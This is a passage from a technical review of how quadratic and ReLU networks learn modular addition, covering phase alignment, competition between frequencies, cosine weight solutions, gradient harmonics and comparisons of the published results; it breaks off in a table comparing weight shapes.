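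(The paper prints a minus sign inside the bracket of the third equation. The plus sign follows from its separate equations for the two phases, and the choice affects the speed of alignment but not its direction.)

The two magnitudes grow when the misalignment D is within 90° of zero and shrink when it is further away. D moves towards zero from either side unless it is exactly 180°, where it stays, but even the smallest deviation from 180° grows.

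These equations keep α²β · sin D constant, so the misalignment falls as the magnitudes grow. A neuron that starts with α = β and D = 90° comes within 5° of alignment by the time β has grown by a factor of 1.9, and within 1° by the time the factor is 3.1. The weights need to grow only a little in this case, which matters because the equations hold only while the weights are small. If the neuron starts at D = 170° instead, the magnitudes first shrink while the phases turn, and α falls to about 47% of its starting value before growth begins.

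Theorem 5.2 assumes that each of the M neurons starts with one randomly chosen frequency, random phases and the same magnitude κ in both layers, where κ is small compared with M^(−1/3). All the scores are then near zero, because M neurons of this size produce scores of order Mκ³ at most. While the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size, every frequency absent at the start remains negligible compared with κ.

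Theorem 5.3 describes how the phases align in an idealized version of the dynamics that omits the approximation errors. D falls below a small tolerance δ in a time of order 1/(pκ), during which β grows by a factor of order (sin D₀/δ)^(1/3), where D₀ is the starting misalignment. In the limit of infinitely many neurons with uniformly random starting phases, the input phases end up uniformly distributed and each output phase is exactly twice its input phase. Phase averaging requires this kind of spread, so the theorem explains both why the phases align and why the neurons' unwanted terms cancel.

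ReLU breaks only the step of this argument that gives each frequency its own equations. The first-order approximation of the loss still holds, and the neurons still evolve separately. But the average margin of a ReLU neuron doesn't split into a separate term for each frequency, so a frequency that is absent at the start can receive a gradient from one that is present.

### Competition between frequencies

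Theorem 5.2 shows that a neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it during training. Ordinary random weights contain every frequency, so something else must explain why one comes to dominate.

With the square activation, the reason is that growth is faster than exponential. The quantity α² − 2β² also stays constant under the equations above, so α is close to √2 times β once a frequency is aligned and has grown. The second equation then becomes dβ/dt = 2p · β², so doubling β quadruples its rate of growth, whereas under exponential growth the rate would only double.

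If two aligned frequencies in the same neuron start with one 10% smaller than the other, the smaller grows only about ninefold while the larger grows a hundredfold, and the ratio between them rises from 1.1 to 12. This happens without either frequency suppressing the other. The smaller the starting weights are, the more the ratio can grow before the approximation breaks down.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where a frequency's ticket is its starting magnitude and misalignment. Their Corollary 6.1 proves a special case in which all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes and differ only in their phases. Under mild conditions, and with probability approaching 1 as p grows, the frequency with the smallest starting misalignment comes to dominate in time of order log p/(pκ), up to logarithmic factors. When the magnitudes also vary, their simulations show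 that a large starting magnitude and a small misalignment both help a frequency dominate.

The corollary closes most of the gap that Theorem 5.2 leaves, but it still covers only the stage when the weights are small and still assumes that the frequencies evolve independently. The same acceleration also operates between neurons, and He and colleagues report that it makes quadratic networks unstable to train.

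### From one plateau to the next

*Alternating Gradient Flows* analyzes training from small initial weights with squared loss, and follows it past the first stage. It approximates training by dividing the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. All neurons start dormant.

A dormant neuron changes according to its utility, which is the average over inputs of the inner product between the neuron's output and the current error of the active neurons. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of higher utility and slowly grows, while the loss hardly changes. When the first one reaches a length of about 1, it becomes active, and the active neurons reduce the loss until they settle. This changes the error, which gives the remaining dormant neurons a new utility, and the cycle repeats. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

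At the start, the error equals the target. With one-hot inputs, a square activation and mean-centered one-hot targets, a neuron's utility equals its average margin. The first plateau under squared loss therefore has the same objective as the first stage under cross-entropy, which is some evidence that the choice of loss doesn't produce the cosines.

Kunin and colleagues use an approximation of gradient flow to derive the order in which quadratic networks learn the frequencies for modular addition, from the largest Fourier coefficient of the encoding to the smallest. A one-hot vector has the same magnitude at every frequency, so for one-hot inputs the random starting weights have to break the tie. Kunin and colleagues prove that the approximation matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, a simpler class, in the limit of vanishing starting weights. The general case is still unproven,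 so whether the derived order holds for modular addition depends on how accurate the approximation is.

The framework only requires that the activation be zero at zero, which ReLU satisfies. But the homogeneity degree, which is 3 with the square and 2 with ReLU, changes how neurons compete. In the paper's units, a neuron that starts at length 0.01 has to accumulate a utility of 99 to become active with the square, and 4.6 with ReLU. Starting at 0.02 reduces these figures to 49 and 3.9. Other things being equal, doubling the initial length therefore halves the time a neuron takes to become active with the square, but shortens it by only about 15% with ReLU. ReLU also lacks the square's simple formula for the utility, which is a sum over frequencies.

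*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi et al., 2024) addresses a different part of training, the delay in grokking. Early on, a network can be in the kernel regime, where its weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. One-hot vectors carry no information about the order of the numbers, so a training method that treats all labels alike has no basis for connecting 17 with 18. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that no such method can achieve a small error in this regime unless the training set contains a constant fraction of all the pairs.

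That half of their argument doesn't depend on the quadratic activation. In the other half, which does, they prove that quadratic networks generalize from considerably fewer pairs if they reach zero training loss with every weight small. He et al. place this work among the accounts that explain grokking as a move from the kernel regime to a later one in which features change. The work explains why a network has to leave its initial features behind, but it doesn't by itself show that each neuron must adopt a single frequency.

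### When the degree decides what a network can learn

*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with complex weights and an even stricter polynomial activation, z^d for a whole number d. This activation is holomorphic, which here means that it uses powers of z but never its complex conjugate. The network receives a number a as the point ζᵃ on the unit circle, where ζ = exp(2πi/p), and the target for an answer c is ζᶜ.

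Each hidden neuron computes (W₁ζᵃ + W₂ζᵇ)^d, which expands by the binomial theorem into a combination of the d + 1 functions ζ^(ℓa + (d − ℓ)b), with ℓ from 0 to d. Adding neurons changes only their coefficients. For non-negative whole numbers m and n that are small compared with p, the network can therefore compute ma + nb modulo p if and only if m + n = d. Ordinary addition has m = n = 1, so it requires d = 2. With d = 3, a network of any width cannot compute ordinary addition or fit the training examples, because the target is orthogonal to every function the network can produce.

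Kam and colleagues tested this with p = 97, 128 hidden neurons and 40% of the pairs as training data. They trained on 39 tasks with every degree from 2 to 6 and three random seeds, for a total of 585 runs. The criterion predicted that 510 runs would fail and 75 would succeed, and it was wrong about only one. That run, a + 5b with d = 6, succeeded when they trained it for longer and limited the size of the gradients. No run memorized its training pairs and then failed on the others. By contrast, a ReLU network trained on the same 39 tasks fitted the training data every time, and on the harder tasks it generalized only thousands of steps later.

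The strict rule m + n = d depends largely on the fixed encoding, however. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own encoding of the numbers, 38 of the 39 tasks succeeded at every degree, and only multiplication, ab, still failed. A network with a cubic activation can then compute a + b by encoding a as ζᵃ and b as ζ^(49b), since squaring the second gives ζ^(98b) = ζᵇ when p = 97. One number has twice the frequency of the other, much as in the best neurons for a cube in the average-margin calculation. This version is closer to one-hot networks, which also learn their encoding of the inputs. It suggests that a network can still learn addition when the degree is mismatched, though the mismatch changes the relation between the frequencies.

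The holomorphic network also differs from the real quadratic one in the tasks it can learn. With the fixed encoding, it would need d = 97 to learn subtraction. A real cosine combines rotations in both directions, so a real square produces waves in a − b and a + b equally easily.

The table lists the results that depend on a polynomial activation to isolate frequencies or limit what the network can express. The last column gives the step that holds for the polynomial and fails for ReLU.

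| Result | Activation | Loss | Norm or initialization | Step that fails for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, largest margin | x² | Cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty | L(2,3) norm | A neuron's average margin splits by frequency |
| Li and colleagues, d numbers | xᵈ | Cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty | L(2,d+1) norm | Only the product of all d input weights survives averaging |
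| Tian, composed solutions | x² | Modified squared loss | None for the constructions | Sums of products of Fourier coefficients determine the loss |
| He and colleagues, Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 | x² | Cross-entropy | Small weights, one frequency per neuron | Each frequency has its own equations |
| He and colleagues, Corollary 6.1 | x² | Cross-entropy | Small weights, equal magnitudes at all frequencies | Frequencies grow independently |
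| *Alternating Gradient Flows*, order of frequencies | x² | Squared loss | Small random weights | A neuron's utility splits by frequency |
| Kam and colleagues, learnable functions | z^d, complex | Squared loss | Random complex weights, fixed encoding | The output stays within d + 1 functions at any width |

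## What the same weights compute when the activation is ReLU

If we keep the cosine weights and aligned phases of the explicit quadratic solution and change only the activation to ReLU, the network still adds modulo p. We can show this by calculation, without training. The output still contains the desired wave, but with a smaller coefficient. Tied weights still produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, though these are lower than with the square. The phases must be chosen more carefully, because some sets of phases that are exact for the square fail completely with ReLU.

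### The linear half cancels in pairs

Take a neuron with aligned phases and give it a partner whose input phases are larger by π, or half a turn. Half a turn flips the sign of a cosine, so if the neuron's activation receives x, the partner's receives −x. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, so the partner's output phase is larger by a full turn, which changes nothing. The two neurons therefore have opposite inputs and equal output weights, and together they add

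(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) · w[c] = |x| · w[c]

The linear half of ReLU, x/2, has cancelled, and each neuron in effect contributes the even part, |x|/2.

For example, the earlier tied neuron with frequency 1 and phase zero adds nothing to any score on the pair (17, 9) with ReLU. Its partner with phase π has input 0.844, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so it adds 0.576 to the score of the right answer, 3, and 0.844 to the score of answer 0. Both neurons would have contributed equally with the square, but one of them always outputs zero with ReLU.

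The argument holds for both tied and untied weights. It depends on phase alignment, which makes the partners' output weights equal. When phases are spread uniformly around the circle, every neuron has such a partner, at least on average.

### The wave that survives

To see what |x|/2 computes, write A and B for the angles of a neuron's two input waves, as before. The sum of two cosines is a product:

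cos A + cos B = 2 cos s · cos t, with s = (A + B)/2 and t = (A − B)/2

Half the absolute value of the sum is therefore |cos s| · |cos t|. With aligned phases the output weight equals cos(2s − ω(a + b − c)), so it runs at twice the angle s. What matters is how much of cos 2s there is in |cos s|. The Fourier series of |cos s| is

|cos s| = 2/π + (4/π) · (cos 2s/3 − cos 4s/15 + cos 6s/35 − …)

where the denominators are 4r² − 1 for r = 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the signs alternate. Averaging over s removes every term except cos 2s, because no other term matches the output wave. What remains is

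(2/(3π)) · |cos t| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

For the square, the same steps give cos² t · cos(ω(a + b − c)). Both activations therefore produce the wave that identifies the right answer, but with different coefficients. The calculation uses little about ReLU beyond the fact that |cos s|, like cos² s, has a positive cos 2s term in its Fourier series.

With untied weights and independent uniform phases, t also varies from neuron to neuron, and |cos t| averages to 2/π. A neuron's mean contribution is then 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times the cosine, compared with ½ times the cosine for the quadratic activation. An untied ReLU network with many neurons at every frequency therefore gives all the wrong answers the same score, as the quadratic network does.

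### Tied weights leave lower false peaks

With tied weights, both numbers enter with the same phase, so t = πk(a − b)/p for every neuron of frequency k, and averaging over phases doesn't change it. The wave keeps a factor of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| with ReLU and the square of that factor with the quadratic activation. For the pair (17, 9), the factor at frequency 10 is 0.068 with ReLU and 0.005 with the quadratic activation. The weakest frequencies therefore lose less of their signal with ReLU, though they still lose most of it.

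This factor creates false peaks when we sum over all frequencies. Its Fourier series has waves in every multiple r(a − b), and multiplying them by the wanted wave adds peaks at a + b + r(a − b) and a + b − r(a − b). Relative to the peak at the right answer, a + b, the false peaks have height 1/3 at 2a and 2b, −1/15 at 3a − b and 3b − a, 1/35 at 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a, and so on. The quadratic activation has false peaks only at 2a and 2b, with relative height 1/2.

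Because p = 23 allows only 23 answers, the distant harmonics fall on answers that already have a peak and shift these values slightly. The table gives the result for 17 + 9. Both columns of scores assume magnitudes of 1, five neurons' worth of weight at every frequency and exact phase averaging. Each height is a score minus the level the scores would have without peaks.

| Answer | Position | Height, square | Height, ReLU | Score, square | Score, ReLU |
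|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a + b | 1 | 1 | 26.25 | 7.24 |
| 11 and 18 | 2a and 2b | 0.5 | 0.332 | 11.875 | 2.05 |
| 19 and 10 | 3a − b and 3b − a | 0 | −0.066 | −2.5 | −1.04 |
| 4 and 2 | 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a | 0 | 0.028 | −2.5 | −0.31 |

The remaining answers score −2.5 with the square and between −0.65 and −0.46 with ReLU. The two activations have different degrees of homogeneity, so their relative heights can be compared but their raw scores cannot. ReLU does better on relative height. The gap between the right answer and the runner-up is 67% of the main peak's height with ReLU and 50% with the square.

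Any other pair with a ≠ b has the same 23 scores in a different order, so all these pairs have the same margin. When a = b, all the peaks fall on the right answer. Its score is then 57% higher with ReLU, and 100% higher with the quadratic activation, than when a ≠ b.

### Evenly spaced phases

The analysis so far has assumed that the phases fill the circle. A real network has a finite number of neurons at each frequency, which makes the two activations differ more. The square produces waves with leftover phases of only 2φ and 4φ, so a few neurons with well-chosen phases can cancel them all. With ReLU, the even half produces waves with leftover phases at every even multiple of φ, and the linear half adds waves with leftover phases of φ and 3φ.

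Five equally spaced phases give an exact solution with the square activation. With ReLU, they cancel the waves whose leftover phase is φ, 3φ or any even multiple of φ except multiples of 10φ. The largest surviving wave has a leftover phase of 10φ and comes from the cos 8s term. Its coefficient is 1/63, compared with 1/3 for the signal, so it is 1/21 of the signal's size, or about 5%. The next largest is about 2%, and all the surviving waves together come to less than 11%, which is too little to overturn a lead of 67%. The 55 neurons that solve the task exactly for p = 23 with the square therefore still answer all 529 pairs correctly with ReLU, though their margins are slightly uneven.

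Three equally spaced phases are also exact for the square, but they fail with ReLU. Tripling 0°, 120° and 240° gives 0° each time, so the 3φ waves from the linear half add up instead of cancelling. They are 3π/4, or about 2.4, times as large as the signal, and they create peaks at the answers −a and −b. On the pair (17, 9), the 33-neuron network scores answers 6 and 14 about twice as high as the right answer. The phases fail because none has a partner half a turn away to cancel its x/2 term, and three phases are too few to cancel it in any other way.

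Ten equally spaced phases give the same error as five because they consist of the original five and their partners, and |x| takes the same value for a neuron and its partner. Seven phases reduce the largest error to 2.1%, and eleven reduce it to 0.8%. For an odd number of phases, the error shrinks roughly as the inverse square of that number, so ReLU needs only a modest number of neurons per frequency if their phases are evenly spaced.

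### Random phases

Random phases are much less efficient. An untied neuron's contribution to the right answer has a mean of 0.135 and a standard deviation of about 0.48 with ReLU, compared with 0.5 and about 1 with the square. If p = 23, the frequencies are evenly represented, and the scores are approximately normal, a 99% chance of a correct answer on one given pair takes about 270 neurons with ReLU and about 90 with the square. This agrees with Gromov's report, made without proof, that his weights also work with ReLU but need more neurons.

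*Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves in Proposition 3 that the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of hidden neurons, D, grows. The proof assumes that p is an odd prime and allows each neuron to have any non-zero frequency. Each neuron has two independent, uniformly random phases, and its output phase is their sum.

The proof computes the mean of 4/(3π²) times the cosine and then limits how far the average over neurons can stray from it. One neuron's contribution to a score always lies between −2 and 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded quantities, therefore applies to each of the p scores. The probability of a wrong answer on a fixed pair is at most

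2p · exp(−DΔ²/72), with Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

This bound is very loose at realistic widths. For p = 23, Δ is only 0.005, and the bound falls below 1% only when D reaches about 24 million. Much of the looseness comes from allowing any choice of frequencies, including the same one for every neuron, in which case the answers next to the right one score almost as high. If the neurons divide evenly among the 11 frequencies, the same proof works with Δ = 0.141 and needs about 30,000 neurons. That is still about a hundred times the few hundred neurons that are enough, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of a neuron's contribution and doesn't use its much smaller variance.

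The proposition shows that random cosine weights solve the task with ReLU in the limit of large width, but it does not address whether training leads to such weights.

### The layer as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) finds the same calculation in trained one-layer ReLU transformers with constant attention, for p = 59. The attention only averages the two numbers, so they interact only in a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. This layer reads both numbers through the same weights, so it is in effect a tied network.

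A sum over neurons with many different phases approximates an integral over the phase. In the notation used here, their identity is

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. Dividing by the length of the circle, 2π, and doubling to account for the 2 in the sum of two cosines gives the coefficient 2/(3π) found above. Yip and colleagues picture each neuron as a rectangle under the curve. Its phase fixes where the rectangle stands, the integrand at that phase gives its height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width. The layer adds up the areas, as one would to estimate an integral by hand.

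They wanted to prove, without running the layer on every input, that it does this. The integrand's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so at any point inside a rectangle the height is wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding these errors over the neurons bounds the total error for all a, b and c at once, in time proportional to the number of neurons. They also add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase. Because |x| takes the same value for phases half a turn apart, they can fold the circle in half, which makes the rectangles narrower and the bound tighter.

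Their main analysis bounds the error for |x|/2 alone. The linear half integrates to zero, so a relative error for it has no meaning, but it is also easy to describe exactly, as one list of scores for a plus another for b. An appendix repeats the calculation for the whole of ReLU. (Another appendix prints the integrals of the two halves the wrong way round.)

In the network that Yip and colleagues examine most closely, which uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the proven bound on the relative error is between 48% and 70%. The actual error, measured on every input, is between 3% and 5%. Guessing that the integral is zero would give a relative error of 100%, so the bound is informative, but it accounts for only part of the layer's accuracy. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

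The actual errors also suggest how evenly training spreads the phases. The network has 512 neurons and four frequencies, or an average of 128 neurons per frequency. If those neurons had equal weights, the typical error would be around 30% with random phases and far below 0.1% with perfectly even spacing. The trained network's errors fall between these two values and are much lower than random phases would give.

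Yip and colleagues also trained networks from 151 random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights (excluding neurons whose largest component was the constant). These 100 networks contain 358 network-frequency pairs. In 82% of the pairs, all the measured integration errors were below 0.1, and for these the median bound was 47% of the typical size of the integral. The account therefore fits most of the networks that meet the condition on main frequencies, which a third of the 151 do not.

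### Absolute values in place of multiplication

The factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| first drew attention in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which studies whether networks trained on modular addition always find the same algorithm. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed can multiply functions of the two inputs in its attention layer. Zhong and colleagues call its method the clock. When they made the attention constant, their ReLU transformers instead used a method they call the pizza, whose only non-linear operation is an absolute value.

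The pizza algorithm places each number on a circle and takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, but the midpoints can lie on either side of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity. The paper's worked example uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t once for the cosine of the wanted angle and once, with t shifted by 45°, for the sine, so it needs four absolute values. Each absolute value is a pair of ReLU neurons with phases half a turn apart, so the example is the tied network above with eight equally spaced phases. Its largest error is 3/35 of the signal, or 8.6%, so the five-phase network is smaller and more accurate.

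If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues tested for the factor in a trained network by keeping only one circle of its input encoding at a time. The formula with the factor explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the formula without it explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the pairs right with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles. In exact arithmetic one frequency would be enough, as it is with the quadratic activation, but in a trained network small errors determine the answer for pairs whose factor is tiny, and the other frequencies have to compensate.

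The formula with the factor fits the complete network less well. Yip and colleagues compared all the scores of their main network with both formulas and found an R² (the share of the variance that a formula explains) of 0.86 with the factor and 0.98 without it. When they kept only the contribution of |x|/2, the R² was 0.99 with the factor and 0.85 without it. The even half therefore behaves as the calculation predicts, and the linear half must also contribute to the scores.

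The trained network can lower the false peaks at 2a and 2b because its input weights contain, besides the main cosine, a smaller wave at twice the frequency, with a phase of about 2φ + π. The linear half of ReLU passes this wave on unchanged, and it matches the output wave with the opposite sign, so it lowers the scores of 2a and 2b. If its magnitude were 18% of the main wave's, it would remove both peaks to a first approximation. Zhong and colleagues saw the same smaller waves as extra circles in the input encoding. They estimated that these waves matter little for accuracy, since their network was right on 99.7% of the pairs without them and on all pairs with them.

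### Other ReLU solutions and more than two numbers

ReLU neurons can also approximate the square directly. With one-hot inputs, adding a constant to all of a neuron's input weights shifts the activation's input by the same amount for every pair, so the neuron can have its kink anywhere, even without a bias term. Four ReLU neurons with kinks at −2, −1, 0 and 1 can match x² up to a constant at the whole numbers from −2 to 2, with straight lines between these points.

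Replacing each squared neuron of the 33-neuron network for p = 23 with four ReLU neurons gives a ReLU network of 132 neurons. The constant cancels when the phases are averaged. The remaining approximation error can change the right answer's lead by at most 8.25, and the smallest lead is 8.625, so the network gets every pair right. The same replacement works for any quadratic network, given enough ReLU neurons for each square, so the existence of ReLU solutions was not really in doubt. The five-phase network is more interesting because it is smaller and keeps the cosine weights unchanged.

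When a network adds more than two numbers, the activations differ in what they can express. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study sums of m numbers modulo p in networks that apply the same input weights to every number and have no bias. They prove that such a ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden neurons to get every sum right. For two numbers the bound is negative, so it places no constraint on the number of neurons. For p = 23 and m = 100, it requires at least four.

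Inputs made up of only zeros and ones show why the width has to grow. If j of the m numbers are ones, the correct answer is j modulo p, which cycles through all p values as j increases. Each ReLU neuron's output, as a function of j, is a straight line with at most one kink. Between kinks, every answer's score is also a straight line, so an answer whose score falls below another's cannot overtake it again. The network therefore needs a new kink, and so another neuron, roughly every p steps.

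The square fails much earlier, once there are three or more numbers to add. Every term in its expansion then lacks at least one of the numbers and averages to zero, as in the proof by Li and colleagues. A quadratic network of any width therefore has an average margin of zero and cannot be right on every input. A ReLU network can use the same activation for every m, but the normalized margins of the best ReLU solutions known to Huang and Li shrink exponentially as m grows.

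Huang and Li also prove that no ReLU network of this kind can be right for two different lengths m₁ and m₂ unless the lengths are equal modulo p. This follows from homogeneity alone. If all the inputs are ones, changing their number from m₁ to m₂ multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the ranking of the answers stays the same, but the right answer changes from m₁ to m₂ modulo p. The same limit applies to the square, which is also homogeneous. Huang and Li show that two neurons with a sine activation, however, are enough for any fixed m, and for all lengths at once if the neurons have bias terms.

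## What gradients and margins do under ReLU

A ReLU network with the quadratic solution's cosine weights still adds correctly, but this doesn't show that training would produce those weights. While the weights are small, gradient descent on the cross-entropy increases the average margin whatever the activation, and each neuron evolves independently, so one can calculate which way the ReLU gradient moves an aligned cosine neuron. He and colleagues do this calculation in Proposition 6.3, for tied weights and large p. The gradient leaves the phases aligned at the main frequency but adds harmonics, so the neuron doesn't stay a pure cosine.

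### The gradient of an aligned cosine neuron

Take a tied neuron with input weights α cos(ωj + φ) and output weights β cos(ωc + 2φ). The gradient for the output weight of answer c is the sum of the neuron's activation over the p pairs whose right answer is c, minus the mean of such sums over all answers. The linear half of ReLU drops out, because every number appears equally often in these pairs whatever c is. This leaves |x|/2, which equals α|cos s| · |cos t| in the earlier notation. All p pairs have the same |cos s|, and |cos t| averages 2/π over them when p is large. The gradient is therefore

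(2pα/π) · |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, minus its mean

Expanding |cos s| in a Fourier series shows that this gradient contains a wave at every harmonic r = 1, 2, 3, …, with amplitudes proportional to 1/(4r² − 1). The r = 1 wave, cos(ωc + 2φ), is in phase with the output weights.

The input weight at j matters only for pairs that contain j and make the neuron active. If x is the other number in the pair, the gradient is twice the sum of w[x + j] over all x for which u[x] + u[j] is positive. With θ = ωj + φ, the sum becomes an integral over an arc of the circle when p is large, and the gradient is

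(2pβ/π) · |sin θ| · cos θ

The gradient is zero at the crest of the input wave, where θ = 0. A weight there is large enough to keep the neuron active for every partner x, so the sum runs over all the output weights, which add up to zero. The gradient is largest 45° away from the crest. It raises the wave on either side of the crest and lowers it on either side of the trough, but leaves the crest and trough themselves unchanged. A cosine under ReLU therefore starts to flatten at the top and bottom.

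In terms of harmonics,

|sin θ| · cos θ = (4/(3π)) · (cos θ − (3/5) cos 3θ − (1/7) cos 5θ − (1/15) cos 7θ − …)

The wave at r = 1 is again in phase with the weights, so neither layer's phase changes at the main frequency. This is exact only in the limit of large p. For p = 23, the main wave of the input gradient can be up to about 12° out of phase with the weights, depending on φ, and this error shrinks as 1/p.

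### Which harmonics each layer receives

The input gradient has only odd harmonics, because adding 180° to θ changes the sign of |sin θ| · cos θ but leaves even harmonics unchanged. The output gradient lacks this symmetry and contains every harmonic.

Proposition 6.3, as printed, reverses this rule. It restricts the output layer to odd harmonics and leaves the input layer unrestricted, and the explanation below it repeats the mistake. The appendix derivation restricts the input layer instead, although its last lines have "even" where the equations just above require "odd". The experiment in the paper's Observation 7 is also consistent with the derivation. A neuron that started at frequency 1 developed small input weights at frequencies 3 and 5 and small output weights at frequencies 2 and 3. He and colleagues state the rule correctly in their blog post about the paper.

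The proposition gives the size of the leakage only as "order 1/r²", but the size differs greatly between the layers. Relative to the main frequency, the output gradient at harmonic r has size 3/(4r² − 1), and the input gradient has size 3/(r² − 4) for odd r above 1. The table also shows the frequency at which each harmonic appears for a neuron of frequency 8 with p = 23.

| Harmonic r | Frequency it lands on (k = 8, p = 23) | Output gradient | Input gradient |
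|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.067 |

The blog post treats "order 1/r²" as an exact ratio, giving the third harmonic 1/9 of the main frequency's strength and the fifth 1/25. This estimate is slightly too high for the output gradient and far too low for the input gradient, where the third harmonic is more than five times as strong as estimated. The harmonics make up about 5% of the output gradient's energy and 28% of the input gradient's, nearly all of it at r = 3.

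These are sizes in the gradient, which changes the weights only gradually. If the harmonics did not affect the gradient in turn, the third harmonic of the input weights would reach 30% of the main wave by the time the main wave had doubled. With a square activation, the third harmonic would stay at zero.

### Folding modulo p

Three times 8 is 24, which reduces to 1, so the strongest leakage in this neuron's input weights is at frequency 1, far below its main frequency. Someone who doesn't know the rule could mistake the leakage in the spectrum for noise or a second feature.

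The decay is visible only when the frequencies are sorted by r instead of by size. Since p is prime, the harmonics from 1 to 11 map one-to-one onto the 11 frequencies, so any leakage pattern can be sorted this way.

Folding also makes the parity rule approximate. With p = 23, the odd harmonics 21 and 25 land on the same frequency as harmonic 2. For a neuron with phase zero, they give the input gradient a second-harmonic component about 1% as large as its main component. The even harmonics of the input weights should therefore be very weak in a real network, but not exactly zero.

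### Phases that start out misaligned

Proposition 6.3 shows that aligned phases stay aligned, and the formulas in its proof also show what happens to misaligned ones. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment, as in the quadratic case. For a pure cosine neuron, and keeping only the main frequency of the gradient,

dα/dt = γβ · cos D

dβ/dt = γα · cos D

dD/dt = −γ · (4β/α + α/β) · sin D, with γ = 8p/(3π²) ≈ 0.27p

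As with the quadratic activation, D moves towards zero from everywhere except exactly 180°. Training under ReLU therefore moves the phases towards alignment even when the starting weights are not favourable. The equations ignore the harmonics, which soon become too large in the input layer to neglect, so they describe the start of alignment but don't prove that it completes.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, where each neuron starts with one frequency, the phases do align under ReLU, but they take about 8,000 steps, compared with about 5,000 under the quadratic activation. With the same small starting weights and learning rate, plain gradient descent should align the phases faster under ReLU, because the alignment rate is proportional to the size of the weights under the quadratic activation and independent of it under ReLU. Some other feature of the training must therefore explain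 the step counts.

The same difference affects how neurons compete. With the quadratic activation, larger neurons pull further ahead of smaller ones, which makes training unstable, and He and colleagues suggest gradient descent with normalized steps as a remedy. Aligned ReLU neurons all grow at the same exponential rate, so their relative sizes stay fixed. This is consistent with the stable training they report for ReLU.

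### Random starting weights

Ordinary starting weights contain every frequency, and under ReLU the frequencies in a neuron interact, though less than one might expect. For an untied neuron with random Gaussian weights and large p, the part of the ReLU gradient proportional to the quadratic gradient has about 79% of the energy in the output layer and 48% in the input layer.

This is because, with many frequencies present, the two input weights for a pair behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers. The average of |u[a] + v[b]| over the pairs with a given answer then depends mostly on the correlation between u[a] and v[b], which is the average of the same cross term that the quadratic activation produces. The competition between frequencies can therefore begin much as it does in the quadratic theory, with frequencies that have large magnitudes and small misalignments gaining on the rest.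 But half of the input gradient is a disturbance that the quadratic theory leaves out, so the predicted winner may not win under ReLU.

Smooth activations behave more like the quadratic than ReLU does. The gradient analysis in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers every activation with three continuous derivatives near zero, where it equals c₁h + c₂h²/2 plus smaller terms. When training uses every pair, each input number occurs equally often with each answer, so the leading contribution of c₁h cancels. The c₂ term gives each frequency its own equations, as the quadratic activation does. With weight decay, a frequency comes to dominate a neuron only if its initial weights let it grow faster than the decay shrinks it.

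The experiments in that paper mostly use GELU, a smooth activation that looks much like ReLU at large scales. With small enough weights, a GELU network only uses the part of the curve near zero, which is nearly a parabola plus a straight line. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so its kink matters just as much however small the weights are. The theorems therefore don't extend to ReLU.

The cancellation of the linear term also depends on the data. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, the bound on the error caused by missing training pairs or random labels includes a contribution from c₁. ReLU also has a linear part, x/2, which cancels exactly only on the full set of pairs.

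### Cosines against flatter waves

Because the gradient has components that the weights lack, a pure cosine is not a stationary direction of the ReLU average margin. Some change of shape must raise the average margin without raising the total weight size. The flattening in the gradient suggests trying a square wave, which takes only two values, one positive and one equally negative. (The square wave is a shape of the weights and has nothing to do with the square activation.)

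To compare shapes fairly, we scale the weights so that the mean squares of the two input vectors add up to 1 and the mean square of the output vector is 1. For given input weights, the average margin is largest when the output weight for each answer is proportional to the neuron's average activation on the input pairs with that answer, minus the overall mean. The average margin is then the standard deviation of that average activation over the answers.

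For cosine inputs of magnitude 1, the average activation is (2/π) · |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, where φ is now the mean of the two input phases. Its standard deviation is 0.196. For square-wave inputs, both input weights have size 1/√2. The neuron is active only when both are positive, and it then returns √2. The share of pairs that activate it rises and falls linearly between 0 and ½ as the answer changes, so the best output weights form a triangular wave. The standard deviation of the average activation is √2 · ½/√12, or 0.204, which is 4% more than for cosines.

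A square wave isn't the best shape either. The table includes a wave whose flat top and bottom each take up three eighths of a period, joined by straight slopes that each take up one eighth. All the values are for large p.

| Input weights | Output weights | Average margin, ReLU | Average margin, square activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.191 | 0.707 |
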